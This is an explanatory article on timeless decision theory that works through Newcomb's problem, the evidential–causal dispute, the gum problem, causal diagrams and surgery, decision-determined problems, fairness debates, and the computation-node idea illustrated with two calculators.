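# Timeless decision theory and the logical dependence between an agent and its simulator

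## Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a rule for choosing between actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (then the Singularity Institute), set it out in 2009 and 2010. Decision theory studies what a rational agent should do given her beliefs and desires. In most situations, she can compare the results she expects from each act and choose the act with the best results. The choice is harder when someone has already predicted it and acted on the prediction, perhaps after simulating her, because her choice is then correlated with a fact she can no longer change. An agent who follows TDT chooses as if she determined the output of the abstract computation she runs, wherever it runs, including inside any simulation of her.

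In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) proposed an alternative to causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), whose supporters had by then disagreed for decades. Newcomb's problem, the puzzle that divided them, is still the easiest way to see what they disagree about.

### Two boxes and a prediction

William Newcomb, a physicist in California, devised the puzzle. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), it reached the philosopher Robert Nozick at a cocktail party through the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal, and Nozick's 1969 article set off what the *Journal of Philosophy* called "Newcombmania".

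An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only box B ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a being called the Predictor forecast her choice. It put the million in box B if it expected her to take only that box, and left box B empty if it expected her to take both. The Predictor has played this game many times and has almost never been wrong. The agent knows all this.

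| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The Predictor makes its prediction before the agent chooses. In Yudkowsky's telling, it has already left for its next game, and nothing the agent does now can move money into or out of box B. In his reply to readers' letters for Martin Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Nozick suggested picturing the Predictor as a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains before forecasting what they will do, so the story needs no influence that runs backwards in time. He added that if the Predictor expects the agent to leave her choice to some random event, it puts nothing in box B.

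Of the first 148 readers who wrote to the magazine with a solution, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. The other 22 proposed to cheat or thought the set-up impossible. Professional philosophers slightly favor taking both boxes. In a 2020 survey, 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one, according to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

### The dominance argument

The argument for taking both boxes is that two-boxing dominates one-boxing, which means it turns out better in every state the world might be in. If box B is full, the agent gets $1,001,000 with both boxes and $1,000,000 with one. If it is empty, she gets $1,000 with both and nothing with one. Two-boxing is better by exactly $1,000 in each case. Suppose that box B has no back and that a friend has been looking into it from behind for a week. Whether the friend sees the million or an empty box, the agent will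 leave with $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking one.

Arguments of this form can go badly wrong, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. He ignores the fact that studying changes how likely he is to pass. For this reason, the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a rule that the states in a decision table must be independent of the acts.

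Much of the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what "independent" has to mean in that rule. The contents of box B depend heavily on the choice in the statistical sense, since the box nearly always turns out full for people who take one box, but they don't depend on it causally at all. Using the statistical sense in the rule gives EDT, and using the causal sense gives CDT.

### Evidential and causal expected utility

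EDT is the rule of choosing the act on whose being done the expected utility is highest. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and dollars will do for it here. Written out, the evidential value of an act *a* is

V(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × u(*a*, *s*)

where the sum runs over the possible states *s*, and u(*a*, *s*) is the utility of doing *a* when the state is *s*. The term P(*s* | *a*), the probability of *s* given *a*, equals the probability that *s* and *a* both hold, divided by the probability of *a*. It is the probability that an onlooker would give to *s* on hearing that the agent had done *a*. Yudkowsky's plain-English version of the rule is to take the action that one would be glad to hear one had taken.

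Let the Predictor be right 99% of the time about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. Then:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

An EDT agent takes only box B, even if the Predictor is just slightly better than chance. If the Predictor is right with probability *q*, the expected payoff is *q* × $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,001,000 − *q* × $1,000,000 for taking both, so taking one box is better whenever *q* is above 0.5005. Many of the magazine's readers calculated this threshold themselves and thought it settled the problem.

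CDT is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. It has several formulations. The philosopher David Lewis, in 1981, had the agent divide her uncertainty among hypotheses *k*, each a complete account of how the things she cares about do and do not depend causally on what she now does:

U(*a*) = Σ P(*k*) × u(*a*, *k*)

Unlike EDT, CDT weights each hypothesis by P(*k*), the agent's current probability for it, without revising that probability in light of the act she is considering. The two hypotheses that matter in Newcomb's problem are that box B contains the million whatever she does and that it is empty whatever she does. If *p* is the probability that it contains the million, taking only box B is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and taking both boxes is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. A CDT agent therefore takes both boxes for every value of *p*.

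Robert Stalnaker had proposed the causal approach in a letter to Lewis in 1972. He suggested replacing P(*s* | *a*) with the probability of a conditional, "if she were to do *a*, then *s* would obtain". Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978. Brian Skyrms and Lewis then found ways to do without the conditionals, which have no clear truth value when the act is something like tossing a coin. On every version, the rational choice in Newcomb's problem is to take both boxes.

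A CDT agent who knows that she is one can foresee that she will take both boxes, and can infer that the Predictor very probably foresaw it too. So she should set *p* at about 1%, which makes two boxes worth $11,000 to her and one box worth $10,000. The EDT agent also values two-boxing at $11,000, but values one-boxing at $990,000. They therefore disagree only about what one-boxing would bring, and the CDT agent isn't going to one-box.

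Howard Sobel and other causal decision theorists hold that taking both boxes is rational even if the Predictor is perfect, when the choice seems to be between a million dollars and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their view that even an agent who takes one box and is certain of her million would have done better still by taking both. They grant that one-boxers end up richer but deny that this makes one-boxing rational.

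### The gum problem

EDT would seem a fairly good theory if Newcomb's problem were the only case to consider. Nozick first entertained a similar rule: use dominance when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and otherwise use conditional probabilities as weights. He gave it up because of cases like this one. A man knows that his father is one of two men, one of whom died of an inherited disease that strikes people in their mid-thirties. The gene for the disease also brings a tendency toward scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but becoming an academic would be a sign that he carries the gene, so he chooses baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The son's choice can't change his parentage, and playing baseball only lets him avoid bad news about it.

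Yudkowsky uses a version with numbers. A study shows that people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't. Then a second study turns up a gene, CGTA, which most gum-chewers have, and which makes its carriers both prone to abscesses and inclined to chew. Split by the gene, the death rates look like this:

| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
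| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Chewers do better in both rows. The reason, according to a test-tube experiment, is that saliva produced by chewing gum kills the bacteria that form the abscesses. Gum protects everyone who chews it, and chewers die more often overall only because so many of them have the gene. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox.

Suppose that half of all people chew gum, and that 95% of chewers and 5% of non-chewers carry the gene. Then about 85% of chewers and 15% of non-chewers die of abscesses. (Yudkowsky's story gives 90% and 10% for the first study, which can't be quite right, since no mixture of 89% and 8% comes to 90%.) An agent who follows EDT and doesn't know her own genes uses these conditional figures to compare an 85% chance of death if she chews with a 15% chance if she doesn't, so she avoids gum. She gives up the protection gum would provide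 in order to avoid evidence that she carries the gene.

The CDT agent holds the probability of the gene fixed at 50%, its rate in the whole population. She then calculates a 48.5% chance of death if she chews and 55% if she doesn't, so she chews, which nearly everyone agrees is the right choice.

Philosophers call this family of cases Solomon's problem, after Gibbard and Harper's example in which King Solomon wonders whether sending for another man's wife would be a sign that he is the kind of king people overthrow. In a better-known variant, a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer. Yudkowsky avoids this variant because smoking actually causes lung cancer, and readers find it hard to reason as if it didn't.

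The fault in EDT doesn't depend on particular numbers. In *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, Altair (2013) describes a case in which a parasite, toxoplasma, makes its hosts fond of cats and sometimes makes them ill. Let *s* be the small pleasure of adoring cats and *B* the large harm of the illness. An EDT agent will adore cats only if *s*/*B* is greater than the difference between the probability of illness among people who adore cats and the probability among people who don't. A CDT agent adores cats whenever she enjoys it. Altair objects mainly to EDT having any such condition, since adoring cats doesn't cause the illness.

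### Causal diagrams

Both theories, and later TDT, are easier to compare with a tool from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal diagram is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. Yudkowsky takes over Pearl's example of a slippery sidewalk. The season influences whether it rains and also whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and sprinkler each influence whether the sidewalk is wet, and wetness influences whether it is slippery:

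- season → rain, season → sprinkler
- rain → wet, sprinkler → wet
- wet → slippery

For each variable, one needs only its probabilities given its parents, the variables with arrows into it. The probability of a complete situation is the product of these. Suppose it is summer with probability 25%, a summer day is dry with probability 80%, the sprinkler is on in summer with probability 30%, a sidewalk with the sprinkler on and no rain is damp with probability 99%, and a damp sidewalk is treacherous with probability 80%. Then the probability of a dry summer day with the sprinkler on and a damp, treacherous sidewalk is just under 5%.

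Such a diagram has two different uses. One is conditioning, which means observing one variable and updating the probabilities of the others. Information then flows both with and against the arrows. Rain makes a wet sidewalk likely, and seeing a wet sidewalk makes rain more likely, although wet sidewalks don't cause rain.

The season affects the wetness of the sidewalk only through whether it has rained and whether the sprinkler is on. Someone who already knows both learns nothing more about the wetness from being told the season. Rain and the sprinkler together *screen off* the season from the wetness. In general, a variable screens off A from B when, once its value is known, learning A gives no more information about B.

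One can also intervene. If somebody empties a bucket of water over the sidewalk, it will be wet and probably slippery, but nobody should think rain more likely, because the bucket explains the water. Pearl represents this by *surgery* on the diagram. He sets "wet" to the chosen value, cuts the arrows that lead into it from rain and sprinkler, and recomputes only what lies downstream. The probability of slipperiness changes, while season, rain and sprinkler keep their earlier probabilities. Pearl writes the result as P(slippery | do(wet)) to distinguish it from the ordinary conditional probability P(slippery | wet).

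Surgery also gives the arrows a testable meaning. Wet sidewalks and rain would be correlated whether rain wets sidewalks, wet sidewalks cause rain, or a hidden third factor causes both. An experimenter can tell these apart by wetting the sidewalk to see whether it rains, then seeding the clouds to see whether the sidewalk gets wet.

EDT and CDT differ only in the probabilities they use to weight outcomes. An EDT agent uses P(outcome | act), which conditions on her act as though she had observed somebody perform it. A CDT agent uses P(outcome | do(act)), which treats her act as an outside intervention that gives her no evidence about what came before.

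In the gum problem, the causal graph has arrows from the gene to chewing, from the gene to death, and from chewing to death. An EDT agent who conditions on chewing also updates its probability of having the gene, and therefore its probability of death. A CDT agent cuts the arrow from the gene to chewing, so it counts only the gum's benefit.

Ellery Eells defended EDT with the "tickle defence". An agent who notices her own urge to chew has already learned that she probably has the gene. This knowledge screens off the act from the gene, so chewing gives her no further evidence that she has it. But Eells also concluded, from a more elaborate version of the defence, that an EDT agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. On his account, then, neither EDT nor CDT recommends both chewing the gum and taking only one box.

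### Nozick's question

Newcomb's problem has a very similar diagram. The agent's state of mind early in the morning influences both the Predictor's forecast, which fixes the contents of box B, and her choice an hour later. The choice and the contents are therefore correlated because they share a cause, which is also largely why chewing and death are correlated in the gum problem. Surgery on the choice cuts the arrow from the state of mind to the choice and leaves the contents of box B unchanged, so the CDT agent takes both boxes. Gibbard and Harper concluded that the two problems have the same structure. By that reasoning, a consistent person must either take both boxes and chew the gum, or take one box and refuse the gum.

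Many people would take one box and chew the gum, a combination that neither theory recommends. In Yudkowsky's admittedly limited experience, this is the usual combination. Nozick proposed an explanation in 1993. He suggested that people compute both the evidential and the causal value of each act, then add them together with some weight on each. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has an evidential advantage of nearly a million dollars, while two-boxing has a causal advantage of only a thousand, so even a small weight on evidential value is enough to favor one-boxing.

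Such a mixture can recommend both one-boxing and chewing the gum. With the figures used above, any evidential weight between about 0.1% and 8.5% does so. But this result depends entirely on the sizes of the stakes. Raising the amount in box A to $100,000,000 and increasing box B in proportion changes nothing, but if the gum were a little less protective, or the gene a little more predictive, a person with the same weights would stop chewing. That would be a strange choice, since the gum would still work.

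Nozick thought, with some unease, that one should take both boxes. But he warned that nobody can settle a hard case just by producing a similar easy one and challenging others to find the difference. Whatever makes one case harder might also be a reason to decide them differently, so anyone who relies on the parallel has to explain why one case is less clear in a way that gives no such reason.

Still, his challenge to the one-boxers stands, and it applies to TDT as much as to anyone's intuitions, since a TDT agent takes one box and chews the gum. In both problems, one act is better whatever the hidden fact is, and the act is evidence about that fact but has no effect on it. The challenge is to explain what difference between the problems justifies following dominance when the hidden fact is a gene but ignoring it when the hidden fact is a prediction.

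## Which problems judge a decision rule fairly

A CDT agent treats Newcomb's problem and the gum problem differently if she can prepare for them. Suppose someone offers her two binding commitments. The first takes effect before the Predictor examines her and makes her take only box B. With a Predictor that is right 99% of the time, this raises her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, because the Predictor will examine someone who is certain to leave the $1,000 behind. The commitment causes this gain in the ordinary way, so she would pay up to $979,000 for it. The second commitment stops her from chewing gum. It can't change her genes, and it raises her chance of dying from 48.5% to 55%, so she wouldn't accept it even for free.

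In *Functional Decision Theory*, a paper on a successor to TDT, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) draw the same contrast using smoking instead of gum. They conclude that the two problems must differ in some way that matters to a decision, even though they look similar. The contrast also supports a criticism of CDT that doesn't rely on EDT, since the CDT agent gets these results from her own calculations.

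### A rule its user would replace

Yudkowsky calls a decision rule reflectively consistent if an agent who uses it never wishes she had a different one. CDT fails this test on Newcomb's problem. The failure is easiest to see in an agent that can edit its own decision rule, as a computer program might.

Suppose that on Monday such an agent learns that the Predictor will examine her on Tuesday and bring the boxes on Wednesday. Editing her rule on Monday is an act like any other, so under CDT she should compare its effects with those of leaving the rule alone. A rule of taking one box on Wednesday is worth $990,000 to her and her current rule is worth $11,000, so under CDT she should stop using CDT.

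But she wouldn't make herself take one box in every game of this kind. An edit on Monday can only affect examinations that happen after it. If another Predictor examined her on Sunday, its box is already full or empty, and on Monday she sees no reason to leave $1,000 behind in that game. Under the rule she writes, she will therefore take one box against Predictors who examine her after the edit and both boxes against those who examined her before it, even if the payoffs and the Predictors' accuracy are the same.

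### The Alphabetical Box

CDT is not necessarily a bad rule just because its own users would abandon it, since the users of any rule would abandon it to do well in some game. Yudkowsky's example is the Alphabetical Box, which pays only agents who choose by alphabetical order.

Suppose the options are "take both boxes" and "take only box B", and the Predictor fills box B only if it expects the agent to pick the option that comes first alphabetically, and to pick it for that reason alone. An alphabetical agent takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000. A CDT agent also takes both, because doing so dominates, and leaves with $1,000. Someone who takes only box B after careful thought gets nothing. Given enough warning, either of the other two would want to become an alphabetical agent.

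Nobody thinks a game that rewards alphabetical choice is a reason to make decisions alphabetically. For any rule, one can describe a game that pays a million dollars to everyone who uses a different rule. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that this applies to their own theory as well as to CDT. So showing that a rule is reflectively inconsistent on some problem proves nothing against it. The objection matters only for a particular class of problems, and anyone who raises it has to specify that class without choosing problems to suit a favorite rule.

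### Actions, decisions and mechanisms

In the Alphabetical Box, two agents make the same choice, but one leaves with about a thousand times as much money because the payoff depends on how an agent reaches her choice. Yudkowsky wants to exclude games like this from the problems used to judge decision rules, but keep Newcomb's problem.

He calls a problem *action-determined* if the agent affects her payoff only through what she physically does. Most everyday decisions are like this, and they may involve chance. A vaccine might fail to protect one recipient in ten, for example, but an agent's reasons for getting the injection don't affect whether it works. CDT is reflectively consistent on these problems because a different rule could change the agent's payoff only by producing a different act, and CDT already picks the act with the best expected effects.

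Newcomb's problem isn't action-determined, since the Predictor responds to the choice it expects and not to the act itself. Yudkowsky therefore widens the class using the idea of a *decision-type*, which is the choice an agent makes in a given decision, being the agent she is, whatever reasoning leads to it. A problem is *decision-determined* if its mechanism refers to no property of the agent except her decision-type. If *a* is her act, *d* her decision-type, *r* the reasoning behind it, and *e* everything outside her, including chance, then:

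- in an action-determined problem, payoff = f(*a*, *e*)
- in a decision-determined problem, payoff = f(*d*, *e*)
- in the Alphabetical Box, payoff = f(*a*, *r*, *e*)

An agent's decision-type determines her action, so every action-determined problem is also decision-determined. Newcomb's problem belongs to the wider class of decision-determined problems. Two people who both take only box B have the same chance of a million dollars, even if one followed EDT and the other acted out of habit.

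Whether a problem meets the definition depends on the mechanism that produces the outcomes, so a record of who got what isn't enough to show that it does. Suppose that everyone who decides to have a certain vaccine stays healthy and everyone who decides against it falls ill. The vaccine may work, or the syringe may contain only water while a gene both protects its carriers from the disease and makes them want the injection. The record would be the same in either case. But if the gene does the protecting, nobody's decision affects their health, and a person without the gene who talked herself into the injection would still fall ill.

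The gum problem is similar. Someone who chose her decision-type by looking up how each type had fared would avoid gum, just as an EDT agent does. Looking at the mechanism prevents this mistake. Strictly, the gum problem isn't decision-determined, because the gene is a property of the agent and affects her chances directly. It becomes decision-determined if we treat the gene as part of her circumstances, like the weather, at its background rate of 50%, and chewing is then the better choice.

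This suggests an answer to Nozick's challenge. The Predictor's forecast depends on what the agent decides, while the gene doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a predictor builds an accurate model of the agent and reasons about her behavior, while a lesion that causes cancer does neither. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still say that by the time the agent chooses, she can't influence the forecast any more than she can influence her genes.

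We can't determine whether a Newcomb game is decision-determined from an accuracy rate like 99% alone, because the classification depends on what causes the errors. The game is decision-determined if the errors are random, and it still is if the Predictor makes more mistakes about two-boxers than about one-boxers. But if the Predictor mispredicts people who have studied decision theory and predicts everyone else perfectly, two one-boxers can have different prospects because of how they reason, so the game is not decision-determined.

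Nozick's own version falls outside it too, because he stipulates in a footnote to the 1969 article that anyone who decides by flipping a coin finds box B empty. If two people both take only box B, one after thinking it over and the other because her coin came up heads, a Predictor that foresees how each will decide fills the box only for the first. The payoff therefore depends on how they chose as well as on what they chose.

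A small change fixes this. Suppose that when the agent has probability *p* of taking only box B, the Predictor fills the box with that same probability. If her coin is independent of the Predictor's, her expected winnings are

*p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000

This increases with *p*, so she does best by taking one box for certain. The Predictor does not need to punish coin-flippers, because they gain nothing by flipping a coin.

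### Decisions the agent "does definitely face"

An agent has a decision-type for every decision she might face. If a mechanism could refer to any of them, the class would include games almost as arbitrary as the Alphabetical Box. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone it predicts would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. People can collect without playing Newcomb's problem, so a one-boxer doesn't get the money because of a choice she may never have to make. One could handicap almost any decision rule this way, by finding a decision it handles differently from other rules and penalizing it for that decision in another game.

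Yudkowsky therefore allows the mechanism to refer only to decisions that the agent "does definitely face". The mind reader's game doesn't meet this condition, but Newcomb's problem does, since the agent has to choose between the boxes whatever the Predictor foresaw.

The clause excludes any payoff that depends on what the agent would do in a situation that may never come about. This also rules out some more serious problems. In counterfactual mugging, a Predictor rewards an agent for what she would have done if a coin had landed the other way. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a man stranded in the desert only if he foresees that the man will pay him later in town, so a man who wouldn't pay never gets to town to decide. An agent might well want a rule that does well in both problems, but a rule could be faultless on every decision-determined problem, in this strict sense, and still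 do badly in Parfit's hitchhiker.

### Gloria

Yudkowsky then describes an agent, Gloria, who maximizes over decision-types. For each choice open to her, she considers how well agents who make that choice can expect to do, given the mechanism, and she is an agent who makes the best one. The argument that nobody beats her goes like this:

1. The problem is decision-determined, so an agent's expected payoff is a function G(*d*) of her decision-type alone, and this function is the same for everyone.
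2. Every agent who faces the problem has one of the available decision-types.
3. Gloria knows the problem in full, so she knows G(*d*) for each of them.
4. Gloria has the decision-type *d*\* for which G is highest.
5. Therefore an agent with any decision-type *d* expects G(*d*), which is no more than G(*d*\*).

In Newcomb's problem, G is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so Gloria takes one box. She also has no reason to want a different rule, because on these problems a new rule could affect her payoff only by changing her decision-type, and she already has the best one. Her rule is therefore reflectively consistent on the whole class.

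The argument is about expected payoffs. A two-boxer whom the Predictor misjudges gets $1,001,000, which is more than Gloria can win by taking one box.

A fair test of a decision rule assumes that the agents have full knowledge of the problem. If Gloria wrongly believed that the Predictor guesses at random, she would take both boxes, and an ignorant person who always takes one box would beat her. That result would reflect her false belief rather than her decision rule. Assuming full knowledge removes such cases, so any remaining difference in expected payoff must come from the agents' choices. Full knowledge requires more than a long record of past games, because agents can't distinguish a vaccine from a gene by the record alone.

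Premise 1 also assumes, less obviously, that G exists independently of what Gloria chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example where this kind of assumption fails. Someone has a copy of Fiona, their ideal agent, and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. Other agents can win this game, but Fiona always loses because the copy does whatever she does. Yet the outcome depends only on whether the two actions match, not on anyone's reasoning.

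They think the game is intuitively unfair to Fiona, and that a CDT agent should have to play against a copy of himself before anyone compares their scores. But they admit they have no principled general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another. *Problematic Problems for TDT* raises the related question of whether games that simulate a TDT agent, regardless of who is playing, are any less fair than Newcomb's problem.

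Yudkowsky and Soares define fairness more loosely than Yudkowsky did earlier. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in the dilemma at hand. The condition about beliefs serves the same purpose as Gloria's full knowledge, and the words "at hand" exclude the mind reader. They say they haven't managed to construct an intuitively fair problem on which their theory loses to a rival, but they acknowledge that they lack a formal criterion for fairness, so nobody can check the claim systematically.

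Gloria's victory follows almost immediately from how Yudkowsky defined her and the class of problems, so the disagreement is over whether performance on that class is a good measure of rationality.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have long asked two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart. In Yudkowsky's earlier post, *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the two-boxer answers that it isn't her fault if the Predictor rewards only people with irrational dispositions, and that it is too late for her to do anything about it.

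This answer goes back to Gibbard and Harper, who took the lesson of Newcomb's problem to be that if someone is good at predicting behavior and pays well for predicted irrationality, irrational people will do well. Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, writing that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million", because there was no million in the box by the time they chose. He preferred to say that the Predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, to avoid suggesting that the irrational choice causes the reward. On this view, a person deserves no more credit for getting rich in Newcomb's problem than for getting rich from the Alphabetical Box.

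Lewis hoped to show that one-boxers should accept this lesson too, since surely a Predictor could reward irrationality whatever rationality turns out to be. He decided that they needn't. Suppose the Predictor changes sides and promises the million to people it expects to make the choice that is irrational by EDT's standards. Let P(*M* | one) and P(*M* | both) be the probabilities that the million is in the box, given each choice. The $1,000 is worth a thousandth of the million, so EDT favors one-boxing only if P(*M* | one) is greater than P(*M* | both) + 0.001. There are three possibilities:

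- If P(*M* | one) is smaller than that, one-boxing is irrational, so the Predictor fills the box for one-boxers. But then P(*M* | one) is close to 1 and P(*M* | both) is close to 0, which contradicts the assumption.
- If it is greater, two-boxing is irrational, so the Predictor fills the box for two-boxers. Then P(*M* | one) is close to 0 and P(*M* | both) is close to 1, another contradiction.
- If the two sides are equal, neither choice is irrational and the Predictor never leaves the million. Both probabilities are then about 0, so they can't differ by 0.001.

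No one can keep a promise to reward an EDT agent for choosing irrationally by her own standards, because a choice becomes rational by those standards once she expects a large enough reward for it. She can miss the reward only if she doesn't expect it. Lewis concluded that the two sides were at a standoff, with each able to hold its position consistently.

His result concerns rewards for making a particular choice. It doesn't rule out a Predictor that rewards people for using a particular rule, as in the Alphabetical Box. So it fits Yudkowsky's distinction fairly well. If Gloria learns that a Predictor will pay her well for a certain choice, she makes it, whereas a CDT agent can learn the same thing and still turn the money down.

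James Joyce gave the two-boxer's case more fully in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). Rachel takes both boxes and gets $1,000, while Irene takes one and gets $1,000,000. When Irene asks why Rachel isn't rich, Rachel replies that she is the type who takes the thousand and the Predictor knew it, so $1,000 was the most she could have got whatever she did. When Irene presses her, Rachel admits she wishes she were more like Irene, since being the type who leaves the thousand behind would have made her rich.

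Irene thinks this settles the matter, but Rachel disagrees. Irene's box was full, so she could have had either $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, and she took the smaller amount. Rachel's box was empty, so she could have had nothing or $1,000, and she took the larger. Rachel envies Irene's options but not her choice. Joyce accepts that Rachel might have good reason to try to change her type before the prediction, but holds that once the Predictor has made its forecast, wishing she were Irene's type gives her no reason to leave the thousand. He can therefore agree that a CDT agent would rewrite her rule on Monday and deny that this shows anything wrong with taking both boxes on Wednesday.

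Yudkowsky replies that the Predictor gave Irene better options only because she is someone who makes that choice. If Rachel envies the full box, she is envying Irene's decision, and a rational agent shouldn't envy a decision she could have made herself. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people may not choose which decision procedure they run, but that it is much odder to claim they don't choose their actions. To get the million, a person only has to take one box predictably.

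They also object to the charge that the game "rewards irrationality". The charge is reasonable against alphabetical choice, because the alphabetical rule is plainly terrible in most other situations. EDT's mistakes in problems like the gum problem likewise give independent grounds for distrusting it. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, holds that the money EDT agents win in Newcomb's problem doesn't vindicate EDT, because their success doesn't generalize. But making the charge against a theory that recommends both taking one box and chewing the gum assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute.

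This reply distinguishes Newcomb's problem from the Alphabetical Box. In the Alphabetical Box, a CDT agent would miss the million even if she made the same choice as the winner. But if she were a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem, the Predictor would treat her like any other one-boxer. The complaint that Newcomb's problem discriminates against her theory therefore fails.

It doesn't refute Rachel, however. She can say that she was never in Irene's situation, because her box was empty and Irene's was full. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer called Chloe similarly objects that her opponent is comparing people who had different opportunities. Rachel and Irene face the same problem only if we sort problems by what each decision-type can expect and ignore what is already in the box, and Joyce has no reason to accept that sorting. When he considers what would have happened if Rachel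 had taken one box, he keeps the box empty, whereas Yudkowsky keeps the Predictor accurate and so supposes that the box would have been full. A test based on decision-types can't show which supposition is right, because it already relies on Yudkowsky's.

Still, Joyce has to accept that a perfectly rational agent, told about Newcomb's problem a day early, would pay up to $979,000 to stop being perfectly rational. Some philosophers can accept that, but it is a serious drawback for someone designing an agent that can edit itself, because the agent won't keep the rule its designer gave it.

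### From Gloria to a procedure

Gloria is an ideal agent whose definition specifies which choice she makes but not how she finds it. An actual agent starts with beliefs about the world, perhaps in the form of a causal diagram, and has to work out from them what each of its possible decisions would lead to. CDT does this by surgery on the act, which gives the wrong answer to Newcomb's problem by Gloria's standard.

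TDT is a procedure meant to reproduce Gloria's choices. In Altair's summary, the agent adds a variable, called a computation node, to her causal diagram to represent the unknown output of her own decision algorithm. She draws arrows from this node to her own act and to anything else in the world that carries out the same algorithm. She then treats the node as her decision, performs surgery on it, and calculates expected utility as a CDT agent would.

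Altair claims that TDT "consistently wins" on Newcomb-like problems. Gloria wins on decision-determined problems by definition, but a TDT agent wins only if its diagram has the right arrows. If it leaves out the arrow from its algorithm to the Predictor's forecast, surgery on the diagram leaves the contents of box B unchanged, and the agent takes both boxes, as a CDT agent would.

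## How two computations can be linked without a cause

The arrow from an agent's algorithm to the Predictor's forecast can't be an ordinary causal arrow, because an algorithm isn't an event that could cause another. Yudkowsky defends arrows of this kind with an example about two calculators, which involves no Predictor and no decision.

### Mongolia and Neptune

Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are each computing 678 × 987, and neither has shown its answer yet. An agent knows that the product is either 669186 or 669168 but has no reason to favor either, so she gives each machine a 50% chance of displaying 669186.

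Suppose she now inspects both machines, down to the last transistor, and confirms that they work properly. Her probability that each display will show 669186 stays at 50%, because she has learned how the machines will multiply but hasn't done the multiplication. (She could trace the circuits step by step to the answer, but then she would have done the multiplication herself.) The probability that both displays will show 669186 is also 50%, rather than the 25% it would be if they were independent, because two working calculators can't give different answers to the same multiplication.

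| Mongolia shows | Neptune shows | Probability if independent | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 669186 | 669186 | 25% | 50% |
| 669186 | 669168 | 25% | 0% |
| 669168 | 669186 | 25% | 0% |
| 669168 | 669168 | 25% | 50% |

Yudkowsky uses bets to show that the mistake loses money. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if both displays show 669186, and another pays $100 if both show 669168. An agent who treats the displays as independent values each ticket at $25, so she will sell the pair for anything over $50. One of the two is certain to pay out, so she can lose nearly $50 to a bookmaker who doesn't know what 678 × 987 is. She would also pay up to $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if the displays differ, which they never will.

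### Why a shared history doesn't explain the match

Correlations between distant objects usually come from a common cause. Suppose someone rolls a die, writes the result on two slips of paper, seals each in an envelope, and sends one to Mongolia and the other to Neptune. Whoever opens the one in Mongolia learns at once what is in the other, although light takes about four hours to reach Neptune. Nothing has traveled between the envelopes. The die roll caused both slips to have the same number, and someone who saw the roll would learn nothing new about one envelope by opening the other.

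Pearl's causal diagrams assume that once we know the values of a variable's parents, the variable is independent of everything that isn't downstream of it (the Markov condition). If two variables stay correlated after we have accounted for all their known causes, the diagram is missing a common cause.

With the calculators, there is no physical common cause left to add. The same factory may have built both, and the same person may have keyed in both sums, but these events affect the displays only through the machines' present states, which the agent has already inspected. By the Markov condition, once the starting states are known, one display should give no further information about the other, which leads to the wrong answer of 25%. Yudkowsky first made this argument in a 2009 post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, using calculators on Mars and Venus. He concluded that the displays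 must share a factor the agent hasn't observed, which is the result of the abstract computation.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two working calculators that don't even share a history. They were built on different sides of the universe by humans and aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. The two calculators would still give the same answer to every sum.

An arrow from one display to the other wouldn't work either. In Pearl's scheme, such an arrow means that tampering with the first display will change the second. But if a technician rewires the Mongolian calculator to show 669168, the one on Neptune will still show the true product.

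### The computation node

Yudkowsky therefore adds a variable that isn't the state of any physical object. Its possible values are the possible outputs of 678 × 987, and it has an arrow to each display:

- output of 678 × 987 → display in Mongolia
- output of 678 × 987 → display on Neptune

This variable is a computation node. If *c* is its value, and *m* and *n* are what the two calculators show, then

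P(*m*, *n*) = Σ P(*c*) × P(*m* | *c*) × P(*n* | *c*)

where the sum runs over the two candidates for *c*. Each candidate has a probability of 50%, and a working calculator is certain to show the true one. The probability that both displays show 669186 is therefore 0.5 × 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 × 0, or 50%, and the probability of a mismatch is zero.

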